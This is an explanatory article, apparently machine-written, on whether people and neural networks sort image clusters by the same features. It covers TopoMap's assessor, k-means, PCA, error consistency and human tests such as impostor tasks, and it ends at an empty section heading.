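# Do humans and deep networks group images by the same features? Human judgement of image clusters compared with model accuracy

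## What is being compared when people and a network sort images?

A computer program has sorted small colour photographs into two groups, and no description of either group exists. A person looks through both groups, then decides which one another photograph belongs to. A neural network trained on photographs from the same two groups must also decide where that photograph belongs. The program had already assigned the photograph to one of the groups, so both answers can be marked right or wrong.

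A person and a network can sort many photographs with about the same accuracy while using different features, so their scores alone can't show whether they use the same ones. For example, the person may go by what each photograph shows, while the network's answers follow the brightness of the background.

Such a pile is usually called a cluster, meaning a set of images that an algorithm has grouped because their numerical descriptions are close. A feature is any property of an image that can be used to sort it, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, the brightness of a background or the object in the picture. The central comparison comes from software testing. In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) used an algorithm to sort images into clusters, trained a network to tell the clusters apart and asked people to do the same.

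Clusters that people can understand are of practical use to testers. It is fairly easy to find images on which a recognition program fails, but harder to find out what those images have in common. If many of the failures fall in one cluster, and a developer can see that it holds thick, cramped 5s, they know what sort of image to collect next. An earlier tool, DeepHyperion, produced groups that people could describe because experts defined the features by hand (a digit's luminosity and orientation, for example), which takes considerable work and knowledge of the field.

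### The two image sets

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, usually from 0 to 255, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue.

MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Half come from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read, as LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. No writer appears in both the training and test sets. The makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels and centred it in a 28×28 grid, which gives 784 numbers per image, from 0 for blank paper to 255 for full ink. As a result, the digits differ mainly in handwriting and hardly at all in size or position.

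CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew them from a much larger collection of shrunken web images. The ten classes have 6,000 photographs each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks. A class label indicates only what the photograph depicts, so two photographs of horses can differ in the horse's colour, pose and distance, and in the background.

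### From pixels to clusters

Comparing images by thousands of pixel values is slow, and many of those values are redundant with those of neighbouring pixels. Researchers therefore usually compute an embedding first, which is a shorter list of numbers that represents the image. One method is principal component analysis (PCA), which dates back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson.

An image with only two pixels can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with one pixel's brightness on each axis. If the two pixels tend to be bright together, the points form a long thin cloud along the diagonal, and an image's position along that diagonal describes it almost completely. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the diagonal, so one number can replace two. PCA works the same way on images with 784 or 3,072 pixel values. It finds the direction along which the images vary most, then the direction at right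 angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

Gyimadu and Bell (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Principal Component Analysis (PCA) and Singular Value Decomposition*, set out the steps in matrix form. Put *n* images in the rows of a table *X*, with one column per pixel value, and subtract each column's average to get *X*c. Then compute the covariance matrix

*C* = *X*cᵀ*X*c / (*n* − 1).

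The eigenvectors of *C* are the directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The user puts the *s* directions with the largest eigenvalues in the columns of a matrix *Q*s, and the product *X*c*Q*s then contains *s* numbers for each image. A common rule of thumb is to keep enough directions to cover 90% of the variance. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a closely related method that factors the table itself, as *X* = *UDV*ᵀ, and keeps the patterns with the largest weights. If the user centres the data first, SVD finds the same directions as PCA.

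*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes PCA as a simple, non-parametric method, meaning that the user supplies no model of the data beforehand. The calculation does not use categories such as horse or ship. A dark background changes hundreds of pixel values at once and so strongly affects the result, whereas the shape of an ear, which might separate a cat from a dog, changes only a few.

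K-means clustering then groups the embeddings. The user picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm begins with *k* points as starting centres. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. For example, with the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, *k* = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first round puts 1 in one cluster and the other three numbers in the second. The second centre moves to their average, 7. Because 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7, it moves to the first cluster. The centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, and the final clusters are {1, 2} and {9, 10}.

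De Vita and colleagues compressed MNIST from 784 numbers per image to 86 with SVD, and CIFAR-10 from 3,072 to 98 with PCA. They then used k-means to group the digits into 90 clusters and the photographs into 40, several times the number of classes in each dataset. In the examples they print, the clusters separate 5s by slant, thickness and width, and horses by whether the background is dark, white or a light outdoor scene. Each image's cluster number then becomes its pseudo-label, which training treats as the correct class even though no person assigned it.

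### The network's side of the task

A classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In training, an algorithm runs many labelled images through the classifier and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to bring its answers closer to the labels. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images not used in training.

The standard classifier for images has long been the convolutional network. It slides a small window of weights across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where a pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Further layers process those maps in the same way, and the last layer produces a score for each label. Training sets the weights, so researchers do not choose the features and have to work out afterwards what they are.

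### Making a grouping, recovering it, and using the same features

Guérin, Thiery and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining pretrained CNN feature extractors to enhance clustering of complex natural images* that the same images could be grouped by dominant colour, picture quality or type of background. They aim for the grouping that people would produce, but because that is hard to define, they use class labels as a stand-in.

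In the study by De Vita and colleagues, by contrast, k-means grouped the images using compressed pixels. Neither people nor the network assigned images to groups, though the human class labels helped to set the number of clusters, and the researchers used the network's accuracy to choose among several candidate groupings.

People and the network both tried to recover an existing grouping, which is a different ability from creating one. A person sorting the photographs freely might put all the horses together, yet could still learn within a minute to tell horses on dark grass from horses on white. Good recovery therefore doesn't show that people would have chosen these groups, and poor recovery may only mean that they saw too few examples to work out the principle.

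Recovering a cluster also doesn't show which features a person or network used. K-means worked on 98 numbers per photograph, while the network received all the pixels of the original image and a person sees what the image depicts. If dark backgrounds and animals happen to occur together in a cluster, either feature is enough to recover it.

### Eight invented images

The table below lists eight made-up photographs from two clusters, A and B. The person sorts them by subject, putting animals in A and vehicles in B. The network sorts them only by background, putting dark backgrounds in A and light ones in B. Researchers would say the person relies on a semantic feature (what the image depicts) and the network on a visual one (how it looks).

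| Image | Subject | Background | Cluster | Person's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | horse | dark | A | A | A |
| 2 | deer | dark | A | A | A |
| 3 | dog | light | A | A | B (wrong) |
| 4 | truck | dark | A | B (wrong) | A |
| 5 | ship | light | B | B | B |
| 6 | automobile | light | B | B | B |
| 7 | airplane | dark | B | B | A (wrong) |
| 8 | bird | light | B | A (wrong) | B |

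Both sort six of the eight images correctly, an accuracy of 75%, though they use none of the same features. The difference is visible only in which images they get wrong.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turn this into a measurement. Two sorters with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ whose errors are unrelated will both be right, or both be wrong, on a share of images equal to

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

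For two accuracies of 0.75, the expected share is 0.625. In the table, the person and the network are both right on four of the eight images and never both wrong, so the observed share is 0.5. Error consistency, written κ, is the observed share minus the expected share, divided by one minus the expected share. Here it is (0.5 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about −0.33. Zero means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. Eight images are far too few to read much into the figure.

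A person and a network may use different features even if they give the same answer for every image. Without images 3, 4, 7 and 8, every animal has a dark background and every vehicle a light one, so the person and the network both score 100% and their answers are identical. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer methods for putting a list in order, which always return the same list but use different steps.

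In ordinary recognition tests, the particular wrong answer a person or network gives is another clue. As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) puts it, there is one way to be right and many ways to be wrong. A choice between two piles removes that clue because only one wrong answer is possible.

A published toy example has the same structure as the four remaining images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules also work on new images of the same kind. Only moving the shapes revealed that the network had learned position,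 whereas people typically go by shape. The paper uses the term "same strategy assumption" for the habit of inferring a human-like method from a human-like score. Its illustration is an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were in fact smelling the paint.

### Chance level and correlation

A score means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. In a forced-choice test, where people or models must pick from a fixed set of answers, the chance level is 50% with two piles and 10% with ten classes. A score of 75% on two piles is therefore halfway between chance and a perfect score. Luck can also produce that score when there are few images. Someone who flips a coin for each of eight images gets at least six right (75%) about one time in seven (37/256).

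Unequal cluster sizes also distort the comparison. If 90 test images come from cluster A and 10 from cluster B, a sorter that always answers A scores 90% without having learned to tell the clusters apart. A fair comparison has to give both clusters equal weight.

Researchers who compare people and networks over many pairs of clusters usually report a correlation. The Pearson coefficient, *r*, measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. If *x* is the people's accuracy on a pair and *y* the network's, then

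*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all pairs. It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The *p*-value that comes with it is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two lists were in fact unrelated, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05.

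A high *r* across pairs shows that people and the network find the same pairs easy, but not that they use the same features. Suppose the two invented sorters also judge two more pairs of clusters, with eight images per pair. In one pair, the first cluster contains only animals on dark backgrounds and the second only vehicles on light backgrounds, so both sorters get all eight right. In the other, each cluster has two animals and two vehicles, two dark backgrounds and two light ones, and both sorters get four right. Together with the original table, both sorters' scores are 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is exactly 1, although the person sorted only by subject and the network only by background. The scores match because both sorted the same clusters, and where K-means happened to separate the images cleanly, it separated them by both features at once.

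The coefficient also ignores the level of the scores, so a person who scores 20 points below the network on every pair correlates with it perfectly. A low *r* doesn't prove that the person and the network use different features. If every pair is easy, all the accuracies are near 100% and the small differences between them are mostly luck, so two sorters using the same rule can show a correlation close to zero.

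## How can one test whether people see what a cluster has in common?

People can fail to recover a cluster even when they are able to see what its images have in common, so the result depends heavily on the question researchers ask. Some researchers ask people to name what a set of images has in common, or to rate whether it has anything in common. Others add an image from another cluster and ask people to find it, or show the set and ask which of two new images belongs with it.

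### Asking for a name or a rating

The most direct method is to ask people what the images share. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, had 72 people name sets of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern" if they saw none. An answer such as "dark background" gives a strong hint about which feature a person noticed, while a multiple-choice score does not. But names are hard to mark. "Dogs", "pets" and "brown animals" may all fit the same set, and nobody knows how often a random word would count as right, so there is no chance level to compare against. Instead of marking the names, De Santis and colleagues used a language program to measure how close in meaning different people's names for a set were. This measures agreement, but people can agree on a name that misses what the algorithm used.

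People also vary widely in what they name. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 participants each mapped the concepts they found in an image collection. No concept appeared on all 20 maps, and around 60% were each named by only one participant. Many people listed settings such as healthcare or farms, although they were told to describe visual attributes regardless of the professional context. Someone who doesn't name a cluster's dim, bluish light may have seen it but not thought of it as an answer.

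A yes/no question is quicker. In *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity*, Bloem and Ilievski (2025) showed 12 people five memes (images that people copy, alter and share online) from one cluster and asked whether all five were related. Someone who always says yes would give every cluster a perfect score, so the share of yes answers means little without decoys. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) includes a check of this kind. People first rate how far a set of images shares a concept, then judge whether another image, sometimes a random one, contains it.

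Ratings also depend on what people count as a relation. Bloem and Ilievski noticed that their judges rarely called memes with a shared colour palette related unless the memes had something else in common. Presumably the judges could see the colours and didn't think they mattered. If k-means has grouped photographs by the brightness of the background, a "no" could mean that people missed the brightness or thought it too trivial to mention.

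When people choose between two sets of images, the chance level is again 50%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets was more focused on one thing. Each question received three answers, and the majority answer matched an automatic similarity score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets had nearly equal scores and 93.5% when the scores were far apart. However, people can choose the more focused set without understanding what the images in either set have in common.

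### Finding the impostor

One can use an impostor test, which has a right answer. People see several images from one cluster (the hosts) and one from another (the impostor), and have to pick out the impostor. The more the hosts have in common, the more the impostor should stand out. With four hosts, a random guess is right 20% of the time.

Theisen, Brogan and colleagues (2020) applied the test to about two million images from social media around Indonesia's 2019 presidential election in *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances*. Their program grouped the images into 7,691 clusters by matching small details rather than whole images. After excluding 31 people who failed simple control questions, the researchers had 24,060 answers from 1,838 people, who found the impostor 51.21% of the time. Most of these people were unfamiliar with Indonesian politics. The researchers saw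 this as an advantage because people had to rely on what was visible, but it may also have lowered the score. For example, one cluster held images with a small "01" logo, a sign of support for one of the candidates, which someone who didn't know its meaning could easily overlook.

A clustering can get a high average score even when it is useless. In a second experiment, Theisen and colleagues sorted 44,612 of the images into 100 clusters by several methods. Features from VGG, a standard convolutional network, put about 95% of the images into a single cluster, and most of the other clusters were tiny sets of near-duplicates, in which any outsider is obvious. On average, people found the impostor 80.61% of the time with VGG and 62.42% of the time with the researchers' own method. When the researchers weighted each cluster by its size, the averages were 26.79% for VGG and 57.25% for their method.

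Theisen and colleagues also tried 10,426 images from a Reddit forum for edited photographs. On the largest cluster, which held about half of the images, people found the impostor only 3.33% of the time, far less often than they would have by guessing. A score that low suggests that people saw a pattern that made a host look like the impostor. Theisen and colleagues similarly suggest that people found connections that the clusters were not based on.

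In 2025, Bloem and Ilievski gave 12 judges the same test on clusters drawn from 20,786 memes. Their program first forms small clusters of very similar memes, then adds the others in order of similarity. When it clustered 5,000 memes, the judges found between 93.1% and 98.5% of the impostors. When it clustered 11,000, they found 86.5%, compared with 49.1% in clusters from a standard method that skipped the first step. These averages take cluster size into account. However, only one person judged each set of five, so it is unclear whether judges missed impostors because the clusters were confusing or because the judges were careless.

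The result also depends on how varied the hosts are, because every image looks a little odd among varied hosts. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), people almost always spotted the odd image when the hosts came from one particular collection of textures and the odd image came from another. When the two collections swapped roles, people did only moderately well, so an impostor score does not simply measure the distance between two clusters.

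Finding the impostor also doesn't show which feature a person used. De Santis and colleagues print a question in which the impostor is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat.

### Choosing between two new images

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, wanted a test that required no words and in which people had to learn a cluster from examples. A person sees ten reference images from the cluster and two new images, called queries. One query comes from the same cluster and the other from outside it, and the person picks the one that fits the references better. A guess is right half the time. The average accuracy is the cluster's coherence:

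*C*(*X*) = E[ *z* = *h*(*R*, *x*(*z*), *x*(1 − *z*)) ].

Here *X* is the cluster, *R* the ten reference images, *x*(0) another image from the cluster and *x*(1) the outsider. A coin flip sets *z* to 0, which puts the cluster's image first, or to 1, which puts the outsider first. The person, *h*, looks at the references and both queries and in effect says what *z* was. E is the average over many such questions, each with freshly drawn images and a different person, so *C* is the share of correct answers.

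The clusters came from two self-supervised methods, in which a network learns from photographs without human labels. SeLa learns an embedding and assigns the images to 3,000 clusters at the same time. MoCo only learns an embedding, so Laina and colleagues used k-means to group the images into 3,000 clusters. Both methods were among the best in 2020, but stronger models have since overtaken them. The scores below are therefore out of date, though the test itself doesn't depend on how the clusters were made.

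The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes, and the researchers used those labels to calculate each cluster's purity, or how closely it matches a single label. If *p* is the share of a cluster's images that carry a given label, the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, added up over all labels, measures how widely the images are scattered among them. Purity is

Π = 1 − *H* / log 1000.

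A cluster with only one label has an entropy of 0 and a purity of 1. If the images are spread evenly over 10 labels, purity is 0.67, and over 100 labels it is 0.33. Purity can be high even when a cluster mixes unrelated things, so a cluster that is half zebras and half envelopes has a purity of 0.90.

Laina and colleagues picked ten clusters from each purity band and wrote 20 questions per cluster. Three people answered each question, giving 600 answers for every figure in the table. The outsider was either a random image from any other cluster or an image from the most similar cluster, the one with the closest average embedding.

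| Purity | SeLa, random outsider | SeLa, most similar cluster | MoCo, random outsider | MoCo, most similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
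| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

### Coherent without a label, and hard to tell from a neighbour

With random outsiders, SeLa's coherence rises from 71.8% in the lowest band to 94.2% in the next. Clusters in that second band are still as mixed as if their images were spread evenly over 32 to 63 ImageNet labels, but people recognised new members almost as reliably as they did for 20 of ImageNet's own classes, where they scored 99.0%.

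A cluster can be coherent without matching any label. One SeLa cluster consists of babies, for which ImageNet has no class, and its most common label is "bassinet". Another seems to contain objects made of felt, and another black circles. Dogs tend to cluster by fur, surroundings, activity or pose rather than by breed. SeLa's and MoCo's clusters also resembled each other more than either resembled the ImageNet classes. Their adjusted mutual information, a standard measure of overlap on which 100 means identical groupings, was 44.0 with each other, compared with 40.7 for SeLa and 37.3 for MoCo with the ImageNet classes. Low purity is therefore a poor reason to conclude that people won't understand a cluster, unless the purity is very low.

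When the outsider comes from the most similar cluster, SeLa's coherence lies between 55.3% and 72.2%, even for clusters with almost perfect purity. Both methods produce 3,000 clusters, three times the number of ImageNet labels, so they often split a single subject into several clusters, and the outsider may then show the same thing as the references. Some of these splits are easy to see. SeLa separated portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and indoor volleyball from beach volleyball. In most cases, though, people seem to have found no rule. If they had shared a mistaken rule, they would have picked the same wrong images, but their agreement on SeLa's clusters was low, between 7 and 37 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

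Measured coherence therefore depends partly on the alternatives people are shown. A score near 100% against random outsiders shows that people noticed something the references share, but almost any shared feature is enough to rule out a kettle when the references are dogs on grass. A score near 50% against a neighbouring cluster may only mean that the algorithm split a natural group. De Vita and colleagues also made several times more clusters than their image sets have classes, so some of their neighbouring clusters could well be hard to separate for the same reason.

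Scores from two-choice and impostor tests are not directly comparable because their chance levels differ. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the share of questions on which they know it is (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *p* is the score and *g* the chance level. The 51.21% for the Indonesian images then corresponds to 39%, and the 71.8% for SeLa's least pure clusters to 44%, so the gap shrinks from about 21 percentage points to about 5.

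### Replacing the examples with a sentence

Laina and colleagues then repeated the test with the same queries, but replaced the ten reference images with a short human-written description. They call the resulting accuracy the cluster's describability. Participants only have to use a description, not invent one, so the test separates two abilities that a naming test mixes. The researchers let each person answer only one question per cluster per day, to keep people from learning a cluster through repeated questions.

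Describability was mostly a little lower than coherence. For the ImageNet classes, people scored 95.6% with the class name and 99.0% with example images, perhaps because some names are obscure ("admiral" is a butterfly). But in SeLa's lowest purity band, describability was clearly higher than coherence, at 84.2% against 71.8%. Many clusters in that band are blurry or grainy photographs of unrelated things. Someone who looks at ten of them will probably search for a common object and find none, whereas the description "low quality photo" names the shared feature.

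People could easily see the blur, but had not worked out from ten examples that the blur mattered. When people score poorly on a cluster that k-means has built from some unremarkable visual feature, the cause may be the same. Descriptions did not always work better than examples, since in MoCo's lowest band people scored 78.3% with the description and 89.8% with the examples. When a cluster has no single theme, a short sentence may cover only part of it.

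The researchers also generated descriptions automatically. A captioning program described every image, and a second step chose the caption closest to the others in its cluster and furthest from those of other clusters. People scored nearly as well with these as with the handwritten ones (78.7% against 84.2% in SeLa's lowest band, and usually within two points elsewhere). The method failed on some clusters, describing the felt one as "tennis ball" and the black circles as "cup of coffee". Captioning programs of the time had learned from descriptions of objects and scenes, and seldom of textures or shapes.

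### Tests on units inside vision models

More recent studies use the same designs to examine what a network has learned. Each of a network's internal units responds more strongly to some images than to others, so researchers can treat the images that activate a unit most as a cluster and test whether people see what they share. But many units respond to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses the activity using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each new unit represents one thing.

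De Santis and colleagues compared their image classifier, which sorts images by a small set of learned concepts, with an earlier one called BotCL. Besides the naming task, their 72 participants looked for an impostor among five images and chose which new image completed a set of four. With the new model's concepts, participants were up to 25% more accurate at finding impostors and up to 64% more accurate at completing sets than with BotCL's. On CIFAR-10, some of the new model's concepts were semantic, such as horses and trucks, while others grouped animals or objects with similar dark backgrounds. Even a network trained on class labels can therefore produce groups similar to those k-means makes from compressed pixels.

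*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can score above chance on the two-choice test without knowing what a unit responds to, which matters for all comparisons that use the test. In the usual version, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for units from the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units from ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. They could rule out the new image that resembled the weakly activating examples. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 the easier of the two networks to understand, by 83% to 80%, but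 ViT-B/32 is the easier one when those scores are measured from the new baselines.

The two-pile test that De Vita and colleagues used shows both clusters, so a person who understands only one pile can put everything else in the other by elimination. Laina and colleagues prevented this by showing no examples from outside the cluster. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the two-pile test that makes elimination harder. Both queries are the same photograph with a different part covered, so neither can be dismissed as showing an unrelated scene.

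Instead of giving participants a choice, Colin and colleagues showed them nine images that activate a unit, with the responsible regions marked. Participants then either clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new image or described in their own words what it responds to. The researchers scaled the click score so that chance is 50. Across six vision models, the typical score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised model, to 86 for a model of similar size trained on labels. People generally described units well in the same models where they clicked accurately.

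People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's units, but they agreed with one another least about those units and located them worst. This is a reason to be cautious about ratings of how hard or arbitrary a choice felt, which De Vita and colleagues also collected.

Because such studies are slow and expensive, many researchers rely on automatic scores. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several of these for sparse autoencoders, including a test they devised. In this test, a language model explains a unit using captions of image patches, then uses that explanation to predict how strongly the unit responds to other patches. The established scores did not correlate with one another or with this test, so whether a unit seems clear may depend on the measure used.

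## How does a network's accuracy stand in for a human judge?

De Vita and colleagues needed an automatic score because people could not have judged enough clusters. An algorithm can cluster an image set in many ways, and the clustering they chose for MNIST has 90 clusters, which form 4,005 pairs. Their method, TopoMap, uses a neural network, called the assessor, to judge clusters instead. They reason that if the assessor can learn to tell two clusters apart, the clusters probably differ in some feature that a person could also see.

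### Building the candidates

TopoMap first compresses each image into an embedding, using a method such as PCA, SVD, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) or t-SNE. LDA uses the class labels to find the directions that best separate the classes, while t-SNE arranges the images in two or three dimensions so that similar ones stay close together. De Vita and colleagues left out embeddings from trained recognition networks because the result would depend on how well the network was trained.

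A clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings. Besides k-means, the researchers tried BIRCH, which merges small groups step by step, and two algorithms that choose the number of clusters themselves. K-means and BIRCH need that number in advance. To find it, TopoMap treats the clusters as a crude classifier, which assigns every test image in a cluster the most common class among that cluster's training images. If most of those training images are horses, for example, a test image of a ship in the same cluster counts as a mistake.

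The search begins with as many clusters as there are classes and adds the same number in each round, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10 it tries 10, 20, 30 and so on. It stops when the gain in accuracy per extra cluster, averaged over the last two rounds, falls below 0.001. With ten classes, this means the last 20 clusters together added less than two percentage points to accuracy. The search stopped at 90 clusters for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10.

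De Vita and colleagues expect that once the curve flattens, the clusters have captured all the features that matter for the classes, and further splits would follow noise. But the curve can also flatten because the clusters have little to do with the classes, so splitting them further doesn't help much. This may be why the curve for CIFAR-10 flattened so early, since its clusters generally mix several classes.

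### Scoring every pair

Each combination of compression and clustering produces one candidate, which the researchers call a topographical map. For each map, they train an assessor on the original, uncompressed images, with the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. They give images from small clusters more weight during training so that large clusters don't dominate. The assessor then assigns every test image to a cluster, and TopoMap calculates a weighted pairwise accuracy for each pair.

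Take two clusters, A and B, of which A is the smaller. Let *n*AA be the number of images from A that the assessor puts in A, and *n*BA the number from A that it puts in B. In the same way, *n*BB counts the images from B that it gets right and *n*AB those that it puts in A. The sizes are |A| = *n*AA + *n*BA and |B| = *n*BB + *n*AB, and the weight is *w* = |B| / |A|. The accuracy is

*acc*(A, B) = (*w* · *n*AA + *n*BB) / (*w* · *n*AA + *n*BB + *w* · *n*BA + *n*AB).

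The formula is simpler than it looks. The denominator is *w*|A| + |B|, and because *w*|A| equals |B|, it comes to 2|B|. Dividing the numerator by 2|B| gives

*acc*(A, B) = ½ (*n*AA / |A| + *n*BB / |B|),

which is the average of the two clusters' hit rates. Suppose the assessor gets 30 of 40 images right in A and 108 of 120 in B. The hit rates are 0.75 and 0.90, so the weighted accuracy is 0.825. The long formula gives the same result, with *w* = 3 and (90 + 108) / 240. Without the weighting, the score would be 138 out of 160, or about 0.86, because the larger and easier cluster would count for more.

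A map's final score is the accuracy of its worst pair, and TopoMap keeps the map whose worst pair scores highest. In a small example with three clusters, De Vita and colleagues get pairwise accuracies of 1, 7/12 and 1/2, so the map scores 1/2. An average over all pairs could hide two clusters that the assessor can't tell apart at all. But the score depends on few images. An MNIST cluster has about 111 test images on average, so one more mistake lowers a pair's accuracy by almost half a percentage point.

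The formula also ignores any image that the assessor puts in a third cluster. If an assessor gets 60 of a cluster's 100 test images right and puts the other 40 in 40 different clusters, its hit rate over all clusters is 60%, but in a pair with any one of those 40 clusters it is 60 out of 61, or 98%. Pairwise accuracies are therefore much higher than the accuracy over all clusters. If an assessor's mistakes were spread evenly, a mean pairwise accuracy of 0.999 with 90 clusters would correspond to about 92% of images in the right cluster, and a mean of 0.992 with 40 clusters to about 76%. Both are far better than guessing, which would be right about 1% and 2.5% of the time.

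### The chosen maps

De Vita and colleagues ran the procedure on six data sets: the two image sets, speech recordings of five politicians, Reuters news articles, road images for a self-driving car, and computer-generated images of eyes. The table shows the winning map for each and its silhouette score, a traditional measure of cluster quality.

| Data | Compression and clustering | Clusters | Silhouette score | Worst pair | Mean of all pairs |
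|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVD, k-means | 90 | 0.065 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | PCA, k-means | 40 | 0.023 | 0.919 | 0.992 |
| Speech | t-SNE, k-means | 40 | 0.376 | 0.439 | 0.982 |
| News | PCA, BIRCH | 138 | −0.088 | 0.679 | 0.996 |
| Roads | t-SNE, BIRCH | 9 | 0.380 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Eyes | LDA, k-means | 27 | 0.120 | 0.920 | 0.986 |

On both image sets, the assessor gets more than 90% right even on the hardest pair. But the same paper reports that its mean accuracy on the pairs people later judged was 0.915 for MNIST and 0.856 for CIFAR-10. Both means are lower than the accuracy on the worst pair in the table, which is impossible for the same assessor on the same map. The figures may come from different training runs, but De Vita and colleagues don't explain the difference.

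### Why the silhouette score is so low

The silhouette score compares distances between embeddings and needs no network. For one image, let *a* be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score of the clustering is the average over all images. It runs from −1 to 1. For the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}, the number 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 8.5, so *s* is 0.88, and the average over all four numbers is 0.87. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 means strong clusters and one above 0.25 weak ones. MNIST's 0.065 and CIFAR-10's 0.023 are far below even that, so a typical image is hardly any closer to its own cluster than to the next one.

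One reason is that the images form a continuum. Handwriting ranges gradually from upright to slanted, and k-means divides the images into clusters even if there is no gap between them. Images just on either side of a border therefore look almost the same.

The other reason is the length of the embeddings. Suppose each photograph's embedding has 98 numbers. One is always −1 in cluster A and 1 in cluster B, while the other 97 vary at random with a variance of 1, independently of the cluster. The typical distance between two photographs is √194, or 13.93, within a cluster and √198, or 14.07, across clusters. The silhouette score is then only about 0.01, although anyone who knows which number to check can sort every photograph correctly. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't show that two clusters are hard to tell apart.

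### Why a network can learn these clusters so easily

The borders between the clusters on both image sets are also very simple. K-means puts an image with embedding *z* in cluster A rather than B if *z* is closer to A's centre, *a*, than to B's centre, *b*. In symbols, |*z* − *a*|² < |*z* − *b*|². After multiplying out, |*z*|² cancels and the condition becomes

2(*a* − *b*) · *z* > |*a*|² − |*b*|².

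The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. With PCA or SVD, each of those numbers is a weighted sum of pixel values, plus a constant. So for any two clusters, comparing one weighted sum of pixels with one threshold determines which cluster an image is closer to.

Because neural networks are built from weighted sums, even a single-layer network, much simpler than the assessor, could reproduce all 90 MNIST clusters exactly if training found the right weights. The assessor also had many training images, on average about 670 per cluster for MNIST and 1,250 for CIFAR-10. Its high accuracy on these two maps is therefore about what one would expect from clusters made by k-means, whatever the images show.

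People can't add up 3,072 weighted brightness values by eye, so they can recover a cluster defined by such a sum only if the sum tracks something visible, like a dark background or the slant of a digit. It often does, as with the horse clusters, which have different backgrounds. But the assessor's accuracy would be high whether or not the sum tracked anything visible.

The selection step may favour maps of this kind, because TopoMap keeps the map that a network learns best and simple borders are easy to learn. Weighted-sum embeddings combined with k-means won on three of the six data sets.

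### Learnable groupings that mean nothing to people

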